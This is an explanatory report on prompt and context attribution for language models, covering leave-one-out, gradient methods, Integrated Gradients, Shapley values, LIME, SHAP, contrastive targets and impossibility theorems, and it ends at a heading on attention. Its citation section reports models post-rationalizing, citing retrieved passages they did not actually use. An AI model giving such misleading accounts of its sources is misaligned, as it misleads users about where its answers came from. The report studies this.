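# Methods for attributing language model outputs to parts of the prompt

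## What it means to attribute an output to part of the prompt

Prompt attribution methods explain a language model's output by scoring how much each part of the prompt contributed to it. The prompt is everything the model receives before it answers, including the question, instructions, earlier conversation, and often documents that a search system has fetched. The scored parts can be as small as a word fragment or as large as a document. A lawyer could use the scores to see which clause of a contract contributed most to an answer, and an engineer could use them to find the sentence that led to a mistake. When a method scores only supplied material such as retrieved documents, and not the question or instructions, researchers call it context attribution.

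"Contributed" is a loose word. Most methods pin it down through the probabilities that the model computes as it writes.

### Scoring a fixed response

A language model reads and writes tokens, short strings that may be a whole word, a fragment of one or a punctuation mark. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software around the model picks one, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. If the prompt is $x$ and the response $R$ consists of the tokens $r_1, \dots, r_T$, the probability of the whole response is the product of its token probabilities, each computed from the prompt and all earlier response tokens. Such products shrink quickly (a hundred tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.00003), so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

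$$\log p(R \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(r_t \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1})$$

This log-probability is 0 for a response the model is certain to give, and it falls further below 0 as the response becomes less likely.

To find out what a unit contributed, an analyst can remove or mask it (ablation) and recompute the log-probability of the same response. In the procedure that *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes, the analyst gives the model the altered prompt followed by the original response and reads off the probability of each response token. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, warns that letting the model write a new answer to the altered prompt would answer a different question. To measure how far the prompt supported the words the user received, the analyst rescores those words, because a new answer would only show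 what the model would have written instead.

In an invented example, the prompt is "The meeting is on Tuesday. Lunch is provided. When is the meeting?" and the model answers "Tuesday", which for simplicity counts as one token.

| Prompt | Log-probability of "Tuesday" | Drop from the full prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | -0.2 | |
| Without "The meeting is on Tuesday." | -3.2 | 3.0 |
| Without "Lunch is provided." | -0.3 | 0.1 |

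Ablating each unit on its own, with everything else kept, is the method called leave-one-out. The score of unit $i$ is the drop it causes:

$$\tau_i = \log p(R \mid x) - \log p(R \mid x \text{ without unit } i)$$

Here the first sentence scores 3.0 and the second 0.1, using natural logarithms. Removing the first sentence lowers the probability of "Tuesday" from about 82% to about 4%, while removing the second, about lunch, lowers it only to 74%. Almost any edit to a prompt shifts the probabilities slightly, so a score of 0.1 is weak evidence that the model used the sentence at all. The question has no score because the analyst chose to treat only the two statements as units.

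*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) notes that leave-one-out has a long history in statistics, where it means dropping one data point and refitting the model, and that it overlooks interactions. Suppose the invented prompt also contained "See you at the meeting on Tuesday." Removing either mention of the day would leave the other in place, so both could score near zero even though the prompt supplied the answer. Shapley values address this by averaging a unit's marginal contribution over all orders in which units could be added, but they take much more computation. Leave-one-out already takes a lot of computation on long prompts, since it needs one run of the model per unit. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many runs are enough to approximate all the leave-one-out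 values at once, under an assumption of stability.

A method's target is the output it explains, which can be a token, a statement or the whole response. A user may care about only one sentence in a response. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for finding which source in a long context a model used. To handle a statement in the middle of a response, it sums over only that statement's tokens and keeps the response so far in place. Keeping the earlier text can reduce the prompt's measured contribution. If the model has already written "Tuesday", for example, a later sentence that repeats the day draws support from the response itself.

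Nguyen illustrates the problem with a translation of "The dog is black" into "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help to predict "noir", so they can rightly receive high scores if the method scores generated words as well as the prompt. A user who wants to know where the meaning of "noir" came from should hold those words fixed and score only the prompt, in which case "black" scores highest.

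### Training data, internal components and citations

Zhang and colleagues distinguish attribution to the input from two other kinds, attribution to training data and attribution to internal components. For the answer "Tuesday", an analyst studying training data would look for the texts from which the model learned to answer a "when" question with a day, and the direct test would be to retrain the model without them. An analyst studying components would look for the neurons or layers that carried the word from the prompt to the answer, and would test them by disabling or altering them while the model runs. The techniques overlap heavily, since researchers in all three areas remove things, compute gradients and fit linear approximations. A practical advantage of studying the prompt is that an analyst can edit it and rerun the model without retraining.

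The sources that many assistants attach to each sentence can mislead readers, because a source can support a sentence without having caused the model to write it. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) distinguished corroborative attribution, which identifies sources that support a statement, from contributive attribution, which identifies sources that caused the model to produce it. Corroboration does not depend on the model, since the same sources would support the sentence if a different model had written it, whereas contribution rests on a counterfactual about a particular model. Worledge and colleagues defined that counterfactual for training sources as a model trained without the source. In an appendix, they suggested applying the same idea to prompts by considering the output the model would give if the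 source were absent.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues apply the distinction to supplied documents with an example in which a model misreads a fact in an article and writes something false. A corroborative method may return nothing, since no passage supports the false statement. Prompt attribution is contributive, so it should return the passage that the model misread.

A citation can be correct even if the model didn't use the cited document to write its answer. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches documents and places them in the prompt. They define a citation as faithful only if the retrieved document it points to both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. For example, a model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can answer from memory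 and then cite whichever document agrees. They call this post-rationalization, and their experiment found unfaithful citations at rates of up to 57%.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test with better controls on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The model answered questions from five passages and cited one passage per sentence. The researchers then copied four words from a sentence in the answer to the end of a passage that the sentence had not cited, and ran the model again. In one case, the model had named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. After the researchers added four words to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary.

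The citation moved to the altered passage for 9.1% to 14.8% of claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 2.9% on a set based on web pages. Three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers showed no improvement. The experiment shows that a small change can move a citation, but it does not identify the passage that produced each answer. That would require ablating the passages themselves.

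Contributive attribution is still ambiguous. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) point out in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* that a passage can contribute through its text or through the knowledge it carries. In their example, a passage of software documentation correctly states that a command works in version 1.x of pandas, a data-analysis library. If the model also learned this in training, removing the passage barely changes the answer, so the passage scores near zero. That score correctly measures what the text did, but it is a risky guide to which passages matter, because a system that discards low-scoring passages could throw away the evidence a reader needs to check the answer.

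### How the methods differ

Methods differ in the model access they need, the size of the input unit, the size of the target, and how their developers package them. *ICX360* (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025), which describes an IBM toolkit for explaining model outputs, sets out the distinctions of access and size used in the rest of this report.

The attribution methods a user can use depend on their access to the model. With text-only access, the user sees the model's words but not their log-probabilities, so they have to generate a new answer from the altered prompt and measure how much it differs from the original. This requires a scalarizer, a function that turns text into a number, for example by rating how similar the two answers are. In the invented example, a model given the prompt without the first sentence might reply that the message gives no date. That reply has low similarity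 to "Tuesday", so the first sentence would get a high score.

With probability access, the user can also read the probabilities the model gives to output tokens. The calculations in the table above need these probabilities for the tokens of a response the user supplies, including tokens the model would no longer choose.

Internal access means that the user can look inside the model while it runs, which in practice requires the developer's own systems or a model with downloadable weights. Some methods use attention weights, which set how much information the model takes from each of the other tokens when it processes a given token. Other methods use gradients. The model represents each input token as a list of numbers, and the gradient measures how fast the target's score would change if those numbers changed slightly. Computing gradients takes far fewer model runs than removing units one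 at a time, but gradients describe the effect of a tiny change, so they may not predict the effect of deleting a whole sentence.

Commercial models often allow only the lowest level of access. According to OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6*, developers can request log-probabilities only if they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer that setting, so their outside users see only text. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, but a user who wants probabilities from them has to explain the model with reasoning off, when it behaves somewhat differently.

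The choice of unit size depends partly on compute. One of the contexts in *ContextCite* has 98 sentences, so leave-one-out would take 98 ablated runs by sentence and many more by word. Small units can also be hard to read, because a token is often only part of a word. Methods can start with large units and split the important ones, or score tokens and combine the scores into words and sentences. The target, which is the output being explained, can also be small or large. A single token is simple to define as a target, but the user has to pick it, and Wei and colleagues suggest that people find explanations of a phrase or sentence easier to interpret.

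Whether attribution methods come as a library or a framework matters mostly to the person running the attribution. A library is a collection of methods that a user can apply to a model of their choice. A framework is a complete procedure, from splitting the prompt to presenting the explanation, and is often designed for one kind of task.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and two standard checks

Attribution scores can look sensible but be wrong. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of more than 110 explanation methods for language-processing models, distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects how the model reached its output, and plausibility is the degree to which it convinces its audience. In the survey's two extreme examples, a copy of all the model's weights would be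 perfectly faithful but convince nobody. A list of the words that people themselves would rely on would be perfectly plausible, even though it contains no information about the model.

People therefore cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it. If an explanation attributes a film review's rating to "the" and "a" instead of "awesome", the method may have failed, or the model may depend on those words because of a quirk in its training data. Lyu and colleagues endorse the rule that tests of faithfulness should not use human ratings of the explanation or human labels for the right answer. They also report that the field has no agreed formal definition of faithfulness, and that researchers tend to define it by whichever test they run.

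For context attribution, Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two tests, and both compare the scores with what happens when units disappear. The top-$k$ log-probability drop removes the $k$ highest-scoring units together and measures the damage:

$$\text{Top-}k\text{-drop}(\tau) = \log p(R \mid x) - \log p(R \mid x \text{ without the top } k \text{ units})$$

A larger drop means the method found units that mattered more. In the meeting example with $k = 1$, a method that ranks the first sentence highest scores 3.0, and one that ranks the lunch sentence highest scores 0.1. No method can beat leave-one-out at $k = 1$, since leave-one-out measures this drop for every unit. This is not guaranteed for larger $k$, because removing one of two units that repeat each other may cause almost no drop even when removing both causes a large one.

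The linear datamodeling score (LDS) covers all the units, including those at the bottom of the ranking. The analyst draws $m$ random ablations. Each is a list $v_j$ with a 1 for every unit that stays and a 0 for every unit that goes. The predicted effect of an ablation is the sum of the scores of the units that stay, and the actual effect is the probability of the original response under the shortened prompt $x_{v_j}$:

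$$\hat f(v_j) = \sum_i \tau_i v_{ji}, \qquad f(v_j) = p(R \mid x_{v_j}), \qquad \text{LDS}(\tau) = \rho\big(\{f(v_j)\}, \{\hat f(v_j)\}\big)$$

Here $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order, around 0 when their orders are unrelated and -1 when one reverses the other. Suppose that removing both sentences of the invented prompt lowers the log-probability to -3.5. The four possible prompts, from the full one to the bare question, then have predicted effects of 3.1, 3.0, 0.1 and 0 and log-probabilities of -0.2, -0.3, -3.2 and -3.5. The orders agree, so the LDS is 1. With so few units, the LDS is a weak test, because swapping the two sentences' scores, which gets the example completely wrong, would still yield 0.8. The LDS also ignores magnitudes, so scores of 30 and 1 would give the same result as 3.0 and 0.1.

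*TRAK* (Park et al., 2023) introduced the measure for work on training data. There, measuring each actual effect requires retraining a model on a random part of the data. Chance variation between training runs adds noise to the result, and *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) derives corrections for it. For prompts, measuring each actual effect takes one run of an existing model on a fixed response, so there is no retraining noise to correct.

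Both checks measure how much a part of the prompt contributes by how much the output changes when that part is removed. Critics dispute this, partly because a prompt with parts removed may be unlike anything the model normally processes. Trinh and colleagues add that neither check can expose the problem in their pandas example. The passage supports the answer, but removing it changes little, so a method that gives it a score near zero still passes.

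## Gradients, deletions and Shapley values, 2013 to 2022

Researchers developed most of the basic attribution methods for classifiers, which assign each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "dog" or "cat" for a photograph, or "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Some methods compute gradients inside the model, and others alter the input and measure how a label's score changes. Both kinds carry over to language models, because predicting the next token amounts to choosing one label from a vocabulary of tens of thousands.

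### Gradient saliency and gradient times input

A linear classifier needs little explanation. Its score is a weighted sum of the input values, and each weight shows how strongly the score depends on one value. A neural network is not linear, but it behaves almost linearly if the input changes only slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used this fact to explain image classifiers. Near a particular image $x_0$, they approximated the score $S_c$ for a class $c$ as

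$$S_c(x) \approx w \cdot x + b, \qquad w = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\bigg|_{x_0}$$

The weights $w$ are the gradient of the score. Gradient saliency scores each pixel by the absolute value of its weight. It takes one forward pass and one backward pass, the same calculation used to train neural networks. The backward pass computes the gradient for every pixel at once, so a larger image does not require more passes.

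A gradient measures sensitivity, which can differ from contribution. Suppose a model's score is $3x_1 + 0.5x_2$, and the input has $x_1 = 0.1$ and $x_2 = 4$. The gradients are 3 and 0.5, but the first term adds only 0.3 to the score while the second adds 2. Multiplying each gradient by its input value gives these contributions exactly. For a neural network, *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) explains that this product is a first-order approximation of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. It estimates the effect of a deletion without running the model on the shortened input.

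### Integrated Gradients

Both methods fail when the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with a function of one variable:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$$

The function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays at 1 after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so gradient saliency and gradient times input both give $x$ a score of 0. Yet $x$ is the only input, and increasing it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. The same thing can happen in a network when the input contains more than enough evidence for the answer.

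Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, compares the input $x$ with a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of information. For images this is often a black picture. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance each feature travelled. For feature $i$ of a model $F$:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

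In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. The average is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the score is 1.

The scores also add up. Integrated Gradients satisfies a property called completeness, which means that the scores of all features sum to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the baseline:

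$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

With one feature, this is the fundamental theorem of calculus. The proof assumes that the model's output is continuous, but it may not be in mixture-of-experts models, because they switch between subnetworks.

Computers approximate the integral by adding up gradients at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because it was highly nonlinear. If the scores do not add up to roughly the total that completeness requires, the approximation needs more points.

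Other paths from the baseline to the input also produce scores with the right total, so completeness alone does not single out the straight line. The 2017 paper argued that the straight line is the only path that treats interchangeable features equally, but other researchers found counterexamples to its uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proved four corrected versions, each showing that Integrated Gradients is the only method in a certain class that satisfies a particular list of properties. These proofs do not settle whether those properties are the ones a user needs, which became the main point of dispute.

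### Erasure

Deleting part of the input and running the model again requires no gradients. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, did this with classifiers that rated the sentiment of film reviews. They erased one word at a time and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. This is leave-one-out with words as units, except that the target is the correct label, which may differ from the model's own answer.

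That choice of target made the method useful for finding the causes of errors. A negative score means the model does better without the word. In one list of such words, "revelatory" had the most negative score, in "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams". The review was unfavourable, and the word pulled the model towards a favourable rating. The list also included "skip" in "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", which was praise.

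Word-by-word erasure, like other leave-one-out methods, doesn't account for repetition. As a numerical example, suppose the meeting prompt includes the second mention of the day ("See you at the meeting on Tuesday") but not the lunch sentence, and that either mention is enough for the model to answer with full confidence.

| Sentences kept | Log-probability of "Tuesday" |
|---|---|
| Both | -0.2 |
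| First only | -0.2 |
| Second only | -0.2 |
| Neither | -3.2 |

Removing either sentence alone changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives each a score of 0, but removing both lowers the log-probability by 3.0. The function $f$ above has the same shape if $x$ counts the sentences that state the day, because a second sentence adds nothing once the first is there.

Li and colleagues partly addressed this problem by training a second model, with reinforcement learning, to find the smallest set of words whose removal would change the classifier's decision. On the meeting prompt, this search would have to remove both sentences to change the answer. It would show that the sentences matter together, but it would not divide the credit between them.

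### Shapley values

Shapley values divide the credit among units by averaging each unit's contribution over the orders in which the units could be added. They come from cooperative game theory, where they are used to share a payout fairly among the players who earned it together. In attribution, the players are the units and the payout is the target's score.

The two sentences in the meeting prompt can be added in only two orders. Whichever sentence is added first raises the log-probability from -3.2 to -0.2 and is credited with 3.0, and the other is credited with 0. Averaged over both orders, each sentence has a Shapley value of 1.5, and the two values add up to the full 3.0.

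Many orders share the same calculation, because a unit's contribution depends only on which units arrived before it. The general formula therefore runs over sets. For unit $i$ among a set $N$ of $n$ units, with $v(S)$ as the target's score when the model sees only the units in $S$:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!} \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big]$$

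The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the units in $S$ come before $i$. With two sentences as the units, it is one half whether $S$ is empty or contains the other sentence.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for every possible set of units, which means $2^n$ runs for $n$ units. That is 4 runs for two sentences, 1,024 for ten, and about $3 \times 10^{29}$ for the 98-sentence context in *ContextCite*. In practice, analysts draw random orders of the units and average each unit's contribution across them. Each order takes about one run per unit, so 100 orders of 98 sentences would take roughly 9,800 runs.

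Shapley values are complete, like Integrated Gradients, but the two methods can divide the same total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight path $x_1$ is always the smaller number, so Integrated Gradients gives it the whole output of 1. Shapley values give each number 0.5, because neither raises the output without the other. They call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

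### LIME and SHAP

Another way to save runs is to fit a simple surrogate model to a sample of ablations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced the best-known method of this type, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), in *Why Should I Trust You?* To explain a text classifier's output, LIME treats each word in the text as either present or absent. It makes many altered copies by removing random sets of words, runs the classifier on each copy, and weights the copies by their similarity to the original. It then selects a small number of words, fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from their presence, and uses the fitted coefficients as their scores.

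In one demonstration, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that separated newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. The highest-scoring words for one message included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned to rely on words in the message headers, which was not apparent from its accuracy.

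LIME works with any classifier, but it can require running the classifier thousands of times. With 5,000 samples, it took less than 3 seconds to explain a prediction from a small conventional classifier on a laptop, and about 10 minutes to explain one from a neural network for images. Because the samples are random, two analyses of the same text can produce different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines the sources of uncertainty in LIME and argues that users should not overlook them.

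The weighting, which LIME leaves to the analyst, also affects the result. In the meeting example, fitting a linear model to all four prompts with equal weight gives each sentence a coefficient of 1.5, the same as its Shapley value. If the full prompt instead has a weight of 1, each prompt with one sentence has a weight of 0.5, and the prompt with neither sentence has a weight of 0.1, both coefficients fall to 0.6. As the weight of the prompt with neither sentence approaches zero, the coefficients approach 0, the leave-one-out score.

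Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed how to make the choice so that the regression returns Shapley values. Their approach is called SHAP, and the version based on regression is Kernel SHAP. It gives an ablation that keeps $s$ of $n$ units the weight

$$\pi(s) = \frac{n - 1}{\binom{n}{s}\, s\,(n - s)}$$

With four units, each ablation that keeps one or three of them has a weight of 0.25, and each that keeps two has a weight of 0.125. The full and empty inputs have infinite weight, which forces the scores to add up to the difference between the model's outputs on those two inputs. LIME gives nearly empty inputs little weight because they are unlike the original. Kernel SHAP needs fewer model runs than sampling orders of the units to reach similar accuracy, but an exact answer still requires all $2^n$ ablations.

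Lundberg and Lee also proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores plus a constant must sum to the model's output; a missing feature must score zero; and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every situation. The proof assumes that "missing" has already been defined. Most models cannot run with a blank in place of a feature, so SHAP averages the output over plausible values for it. To simplify this calculation, Kernel SHAP usually treats features as independent, even though words in a sentence depend on each other.

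The methods differ widely in the compute and model access they require. The table assumes a prompt with $n$ units and a target whose probability the user can measure.

| Method | Access needed | Model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | Internal | One forward and one backward pass |
| Gradient times input | Internal | One forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated Gradients | Internal | Usually 20 to 300 forward and backward passes |
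| Erasure, one unit at a time | Probability | $n + 1$ |
| LIME | Probability | One per sample, often thousands |
| Shapley values, exact | Probability | $2^n$ |
| Shapley values, sampled orders | Probability | About $n$ per order |
| Kernel SHAP | Probability | One per sampled ablation |

Erasure requires access to the model's internals if the analyst zeroes a word's representation instead of deleting the word from the text. For models that return only text, later methods such as TokenSHAP and MExGen use scalarizers, which convert the output text to numbers.

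### Embeddings and baselines

Words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by small amounts, so analysts compute gradients for text using each token's embedding, the list of numbers by which the model represents it. *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents* (2014), an early example, scored words this way in a single backward pass and used the scores to rank a document's sentences. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015) likewise used gradients to measure how much each word contributes to a network's representation of a sentence's meaning.

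The calculation gives one gradient for each of the hundreds or thousands of numbers in an embedding, so the analyst has to combine them into one score per token. *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) compares three common ways: measuring the gradient's overall size, adding up its entries, and multiplying each entry by the matching embedding value before adding (gradient times input). Integrated Gradients also produces a score for each entry, which the analyst can sum.

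The method used to turn a token's gradient into a single score can change the score's sign. Suppose a token has the embedding (1, 4) and the gradient (0.5, -0.2). The gradient's entries sum to 0.3, and their absolute values sum to 0.7. Gradient times input gives $0.5 - 0.8 = -0.3$. A score based only on absolute values cannot show whether the token made the output more or less likely, so it would be a poor choice for a user who wants to know which words made an answer less likely.

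Text also lacks an obvious baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues used all-zero embeddings, reasoning that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. They acknowledged that a zero embedding does not correspond to any valid text. For the translation system, they kept the start and end markers of the sentence and set everything else to zero. Changing the baseline changes the quantity being explained, because completeness makes the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline.

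Deletion methods require a similar choice, since the analyst can delete a word, mask it or replace it. Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, discuss the prompt "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include". Changing only the token "Palm" would name a city that does not exist in Florida, which might affect the model's output. They recommend replacing the whole name with another city, such as Seattle. The score then measures the effect of Palm Coast compared with Seattle, not the effect of mentioning a city at all. Because Seattle is not in Florida, they also suggest treating the city and state as one unit.

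### Contrastive targets

Attribution for a classifier usually explains the score of the label it predicted. Each token from a language model reflects several properties at once, including part of speech, tense and meaning, so an explanation of the token's probability mixes the evidence for all of them. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, give the example of GPT-2 continuing "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Gradient times input usually gives the highest score to the word just before the prediction, in this case "from". That word helps explain why a verb ending in "-ing" comes next, but not why the verb is "barking".

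Their solution is to explain why the model chose one token instead of another, which they call the foil. When they compared "barking" with "crying", the word "dog" favoured "barking". When they compared it with "walking", the word "stop" did. The mathematics hardly changes. If $q(y \mid x)$ is the model's raw score for token $y$ given the prompt $x$, the target becomes the difference between the scores of the actual token $y_t$ and the foil $y_f$:

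$$q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x)$$

The analyst can compute the gradient of this difference, or erase a token and measure how the difference changes. Raw scores and log-probabilities give the same difference, because a log-probability is the raw score minus a term shared by every token in the vocabulary, which cancels in the subtraction.

Yin and Neubig tested the method on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the choice of "themselves" over "herself" should depend on "teenagers". They tested 12 types of contrast on GPT-2 and the somewhat larger GPT-Neo. Contrastive scores generally identified the word that determined the correct form better than ordinary scores did, and ordinary scores did not always beat random numbers. The advantage of contrastive scores tended to be larger when the relevant word was further from the prediction.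 A method scores well on this test if it finds the word that should matter grammatically. By the standard of Lyu and colleagues, that is evidence of plausibility, since a model could reach the right form for another reason.

A second test was more closely related to the model's behaviour. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw a prompt and two candidate words, and predicted which word GPT-2 had favoured. Without an explanation, they were right 61.4% of the time. Accuracy rose to 64.0% with gradient times input and 65.6% with its contrastive version, and to 63.1% with erasure and 64.6% with contrastive erasure. The contrastive versions were significantly better, but the gains were small. On the half of the examples where the model's choice was wrong, even students with contrastive explanations were right only 52.3% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

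Contrastive targets also require the user to supply the foil. This is easy if the user expected a particular answer, such as "Wednesday" instead of "Tuesday", but far harder for a paragraph of generated text, because the alternatives are difficult to list.

### The impossibility theorems

Integrated Gradients and SHAP gained much of their authority from proofs that only they satisfy certain desirable properties. In practice, attribution methods still disagree. *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues, 2025) shows nine methods highlighting markedly different parts of the same bird photograph, and notes that researchers have no ground truth to settle such disagreements.

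Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the properties that make attribution methods attractive can also contribute to their failures. Their theorems cover every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores must add up to a required total. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Gradient saliency, erasure and LIME fall outside the theorems because they are not complete.

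The theorems concern a user who wants to predict how the model will respond if one feature changes slightly. A loan applicant might want to know whether a higher credit score would raise the chance of approval. Suppose the user has two hypotheses, that the output rises with the feature and that it falls, and a rule for choosing between them from the attribution score. Specificity is the rule's worst-case probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true. Sensitivity is its worst-case probability of rejecting the first hypothesis when the second is true. A coin flip achieves 0.5 on each. For every possible rule, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

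$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

No rule can therefore guarantee better results than guessing. The proof assumes that features vary continuously, that the baseline lies outside the small region the user is asking about, and that the class of possible models includes simple functions made of straight-line pieces. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the last condition.

The function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ shows why the theorem holds. With one feature, completeness requires the score to equal the change in output from the baseline to the input, which is $f(2) - f(0) = 1$. The score is positive even though a small change to $x$ at 2 has no effect. The function $x/2$ has the same values at 0 and 2, so it gets the same score, but it is still rising at 2. A third function with those values could climb to 2 at $x = 1$ and still be falling when it reaches 1 at $x = 2$. A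 user who sees only the score of 1 cannot tell these three functions apart. The example that exposed a weakness of gradients therefore also exposes one in Integrated Gradients, whose score correctly gives the total change from the baseline but does not reveal that the output is flat near $x = 2$, as the gradient correctly does.

The theorem covers the worst case, and such functions may be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues added a calculation and an experiment. For a simple family of one-variable curves with a random coefficient, they proved that the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the direction of the curve between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, and used attribution scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated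 Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method performed at about chance on images.

Most attribution methods still describe linear models correctly. For any model, if a change to the input is small enough, the gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to it. For larger changes, the user can try many altered inputs and observe the results. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many tries are needed to detect whether a 5% change in the features can move the output by more than 1%, assuming a limit on how steeply the output can vary. By their formula, five random tries would detect a real effect of one feature more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. Ten features together would require about 20,000 tries. They conclude that users should define the task precisely and then test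 it directly.

The theorems do not apply directly to prompts. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the same result for discrete features that take more than a few values, but a prompt sentence has only two, kept or deleted. Three variants of the meeting example show that the underlying difficulty remains. Each row gives the log-probability of "Tuesday" for a different hypothetical model.

| How the model uses the two sentences | Neither kept | One kept | Both kept | Shapley value of each | Drop from removing one |
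|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | -3.2 | -0.2 | -0.2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Each adds separately | -3.2 | -1.7 | -0.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Both are necessary | -3.2 | -3.2 | -0.2 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

The Shapley values are identical, but removing one sentence has no effect on the first model and the maximum effect on the third. Leave-one-out is the right method for finding out what happens when a sentence is deleted, because it measures that effect directly. The need to divide credit among sentences that repeat each other is a reason to prefer Shapley values.

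Repetition causes trouble for other reasons too. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features cannot correctly describe even some very simple functions when the inputs include a single group of correlated features. It also proves that scores for groups of features can succeed where individual scores fail. In the meeting example, treating the two sentences as one unit gives a score of 3.0 with both leave-one-out and Shapley values.

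## Tracing influence through attention and layers, since 2019

Gradient and deletion methods work on almost any neural network. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and since 2019 researchers have tried to trace influence through the transformer's internal parts. They began with attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, because it already computes a number for every pair of tokens.

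### What attention weights measure

A transformer keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each token and updates it layer by layer. In an attention layer, each position produces a query, a key and a value, which are three shorter vectors. The model compares the query at position $i$ with the keys at positions up to $i$, turns the results into weights, and adds up the values in those proportions:

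$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of a query. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so they resemble attributions. For example, if the last token of "When is the meeting?" has a weight of 0.7 on "Tuesday", this might suggest that "Tuesday" supplied 70% of the answer. The model already computes the weights, so obtaining them takes no extra computation.

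Several factors complicate the link between that weight and the output. Each layer runs many of these calculations in parallel, in units called heads, and the weights differ between heads. A large weight moves little information if the value vector it multiplies is close to zero. The model then adds the attention result to the vector it already had (the residual connection) and passes the sum through a feed-forward network. After the first layer, the vector at "Tuesday" also contains information from earlier tokens, so a weight on that position is no longer a weight on the word alone.

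### The dispute of 2019

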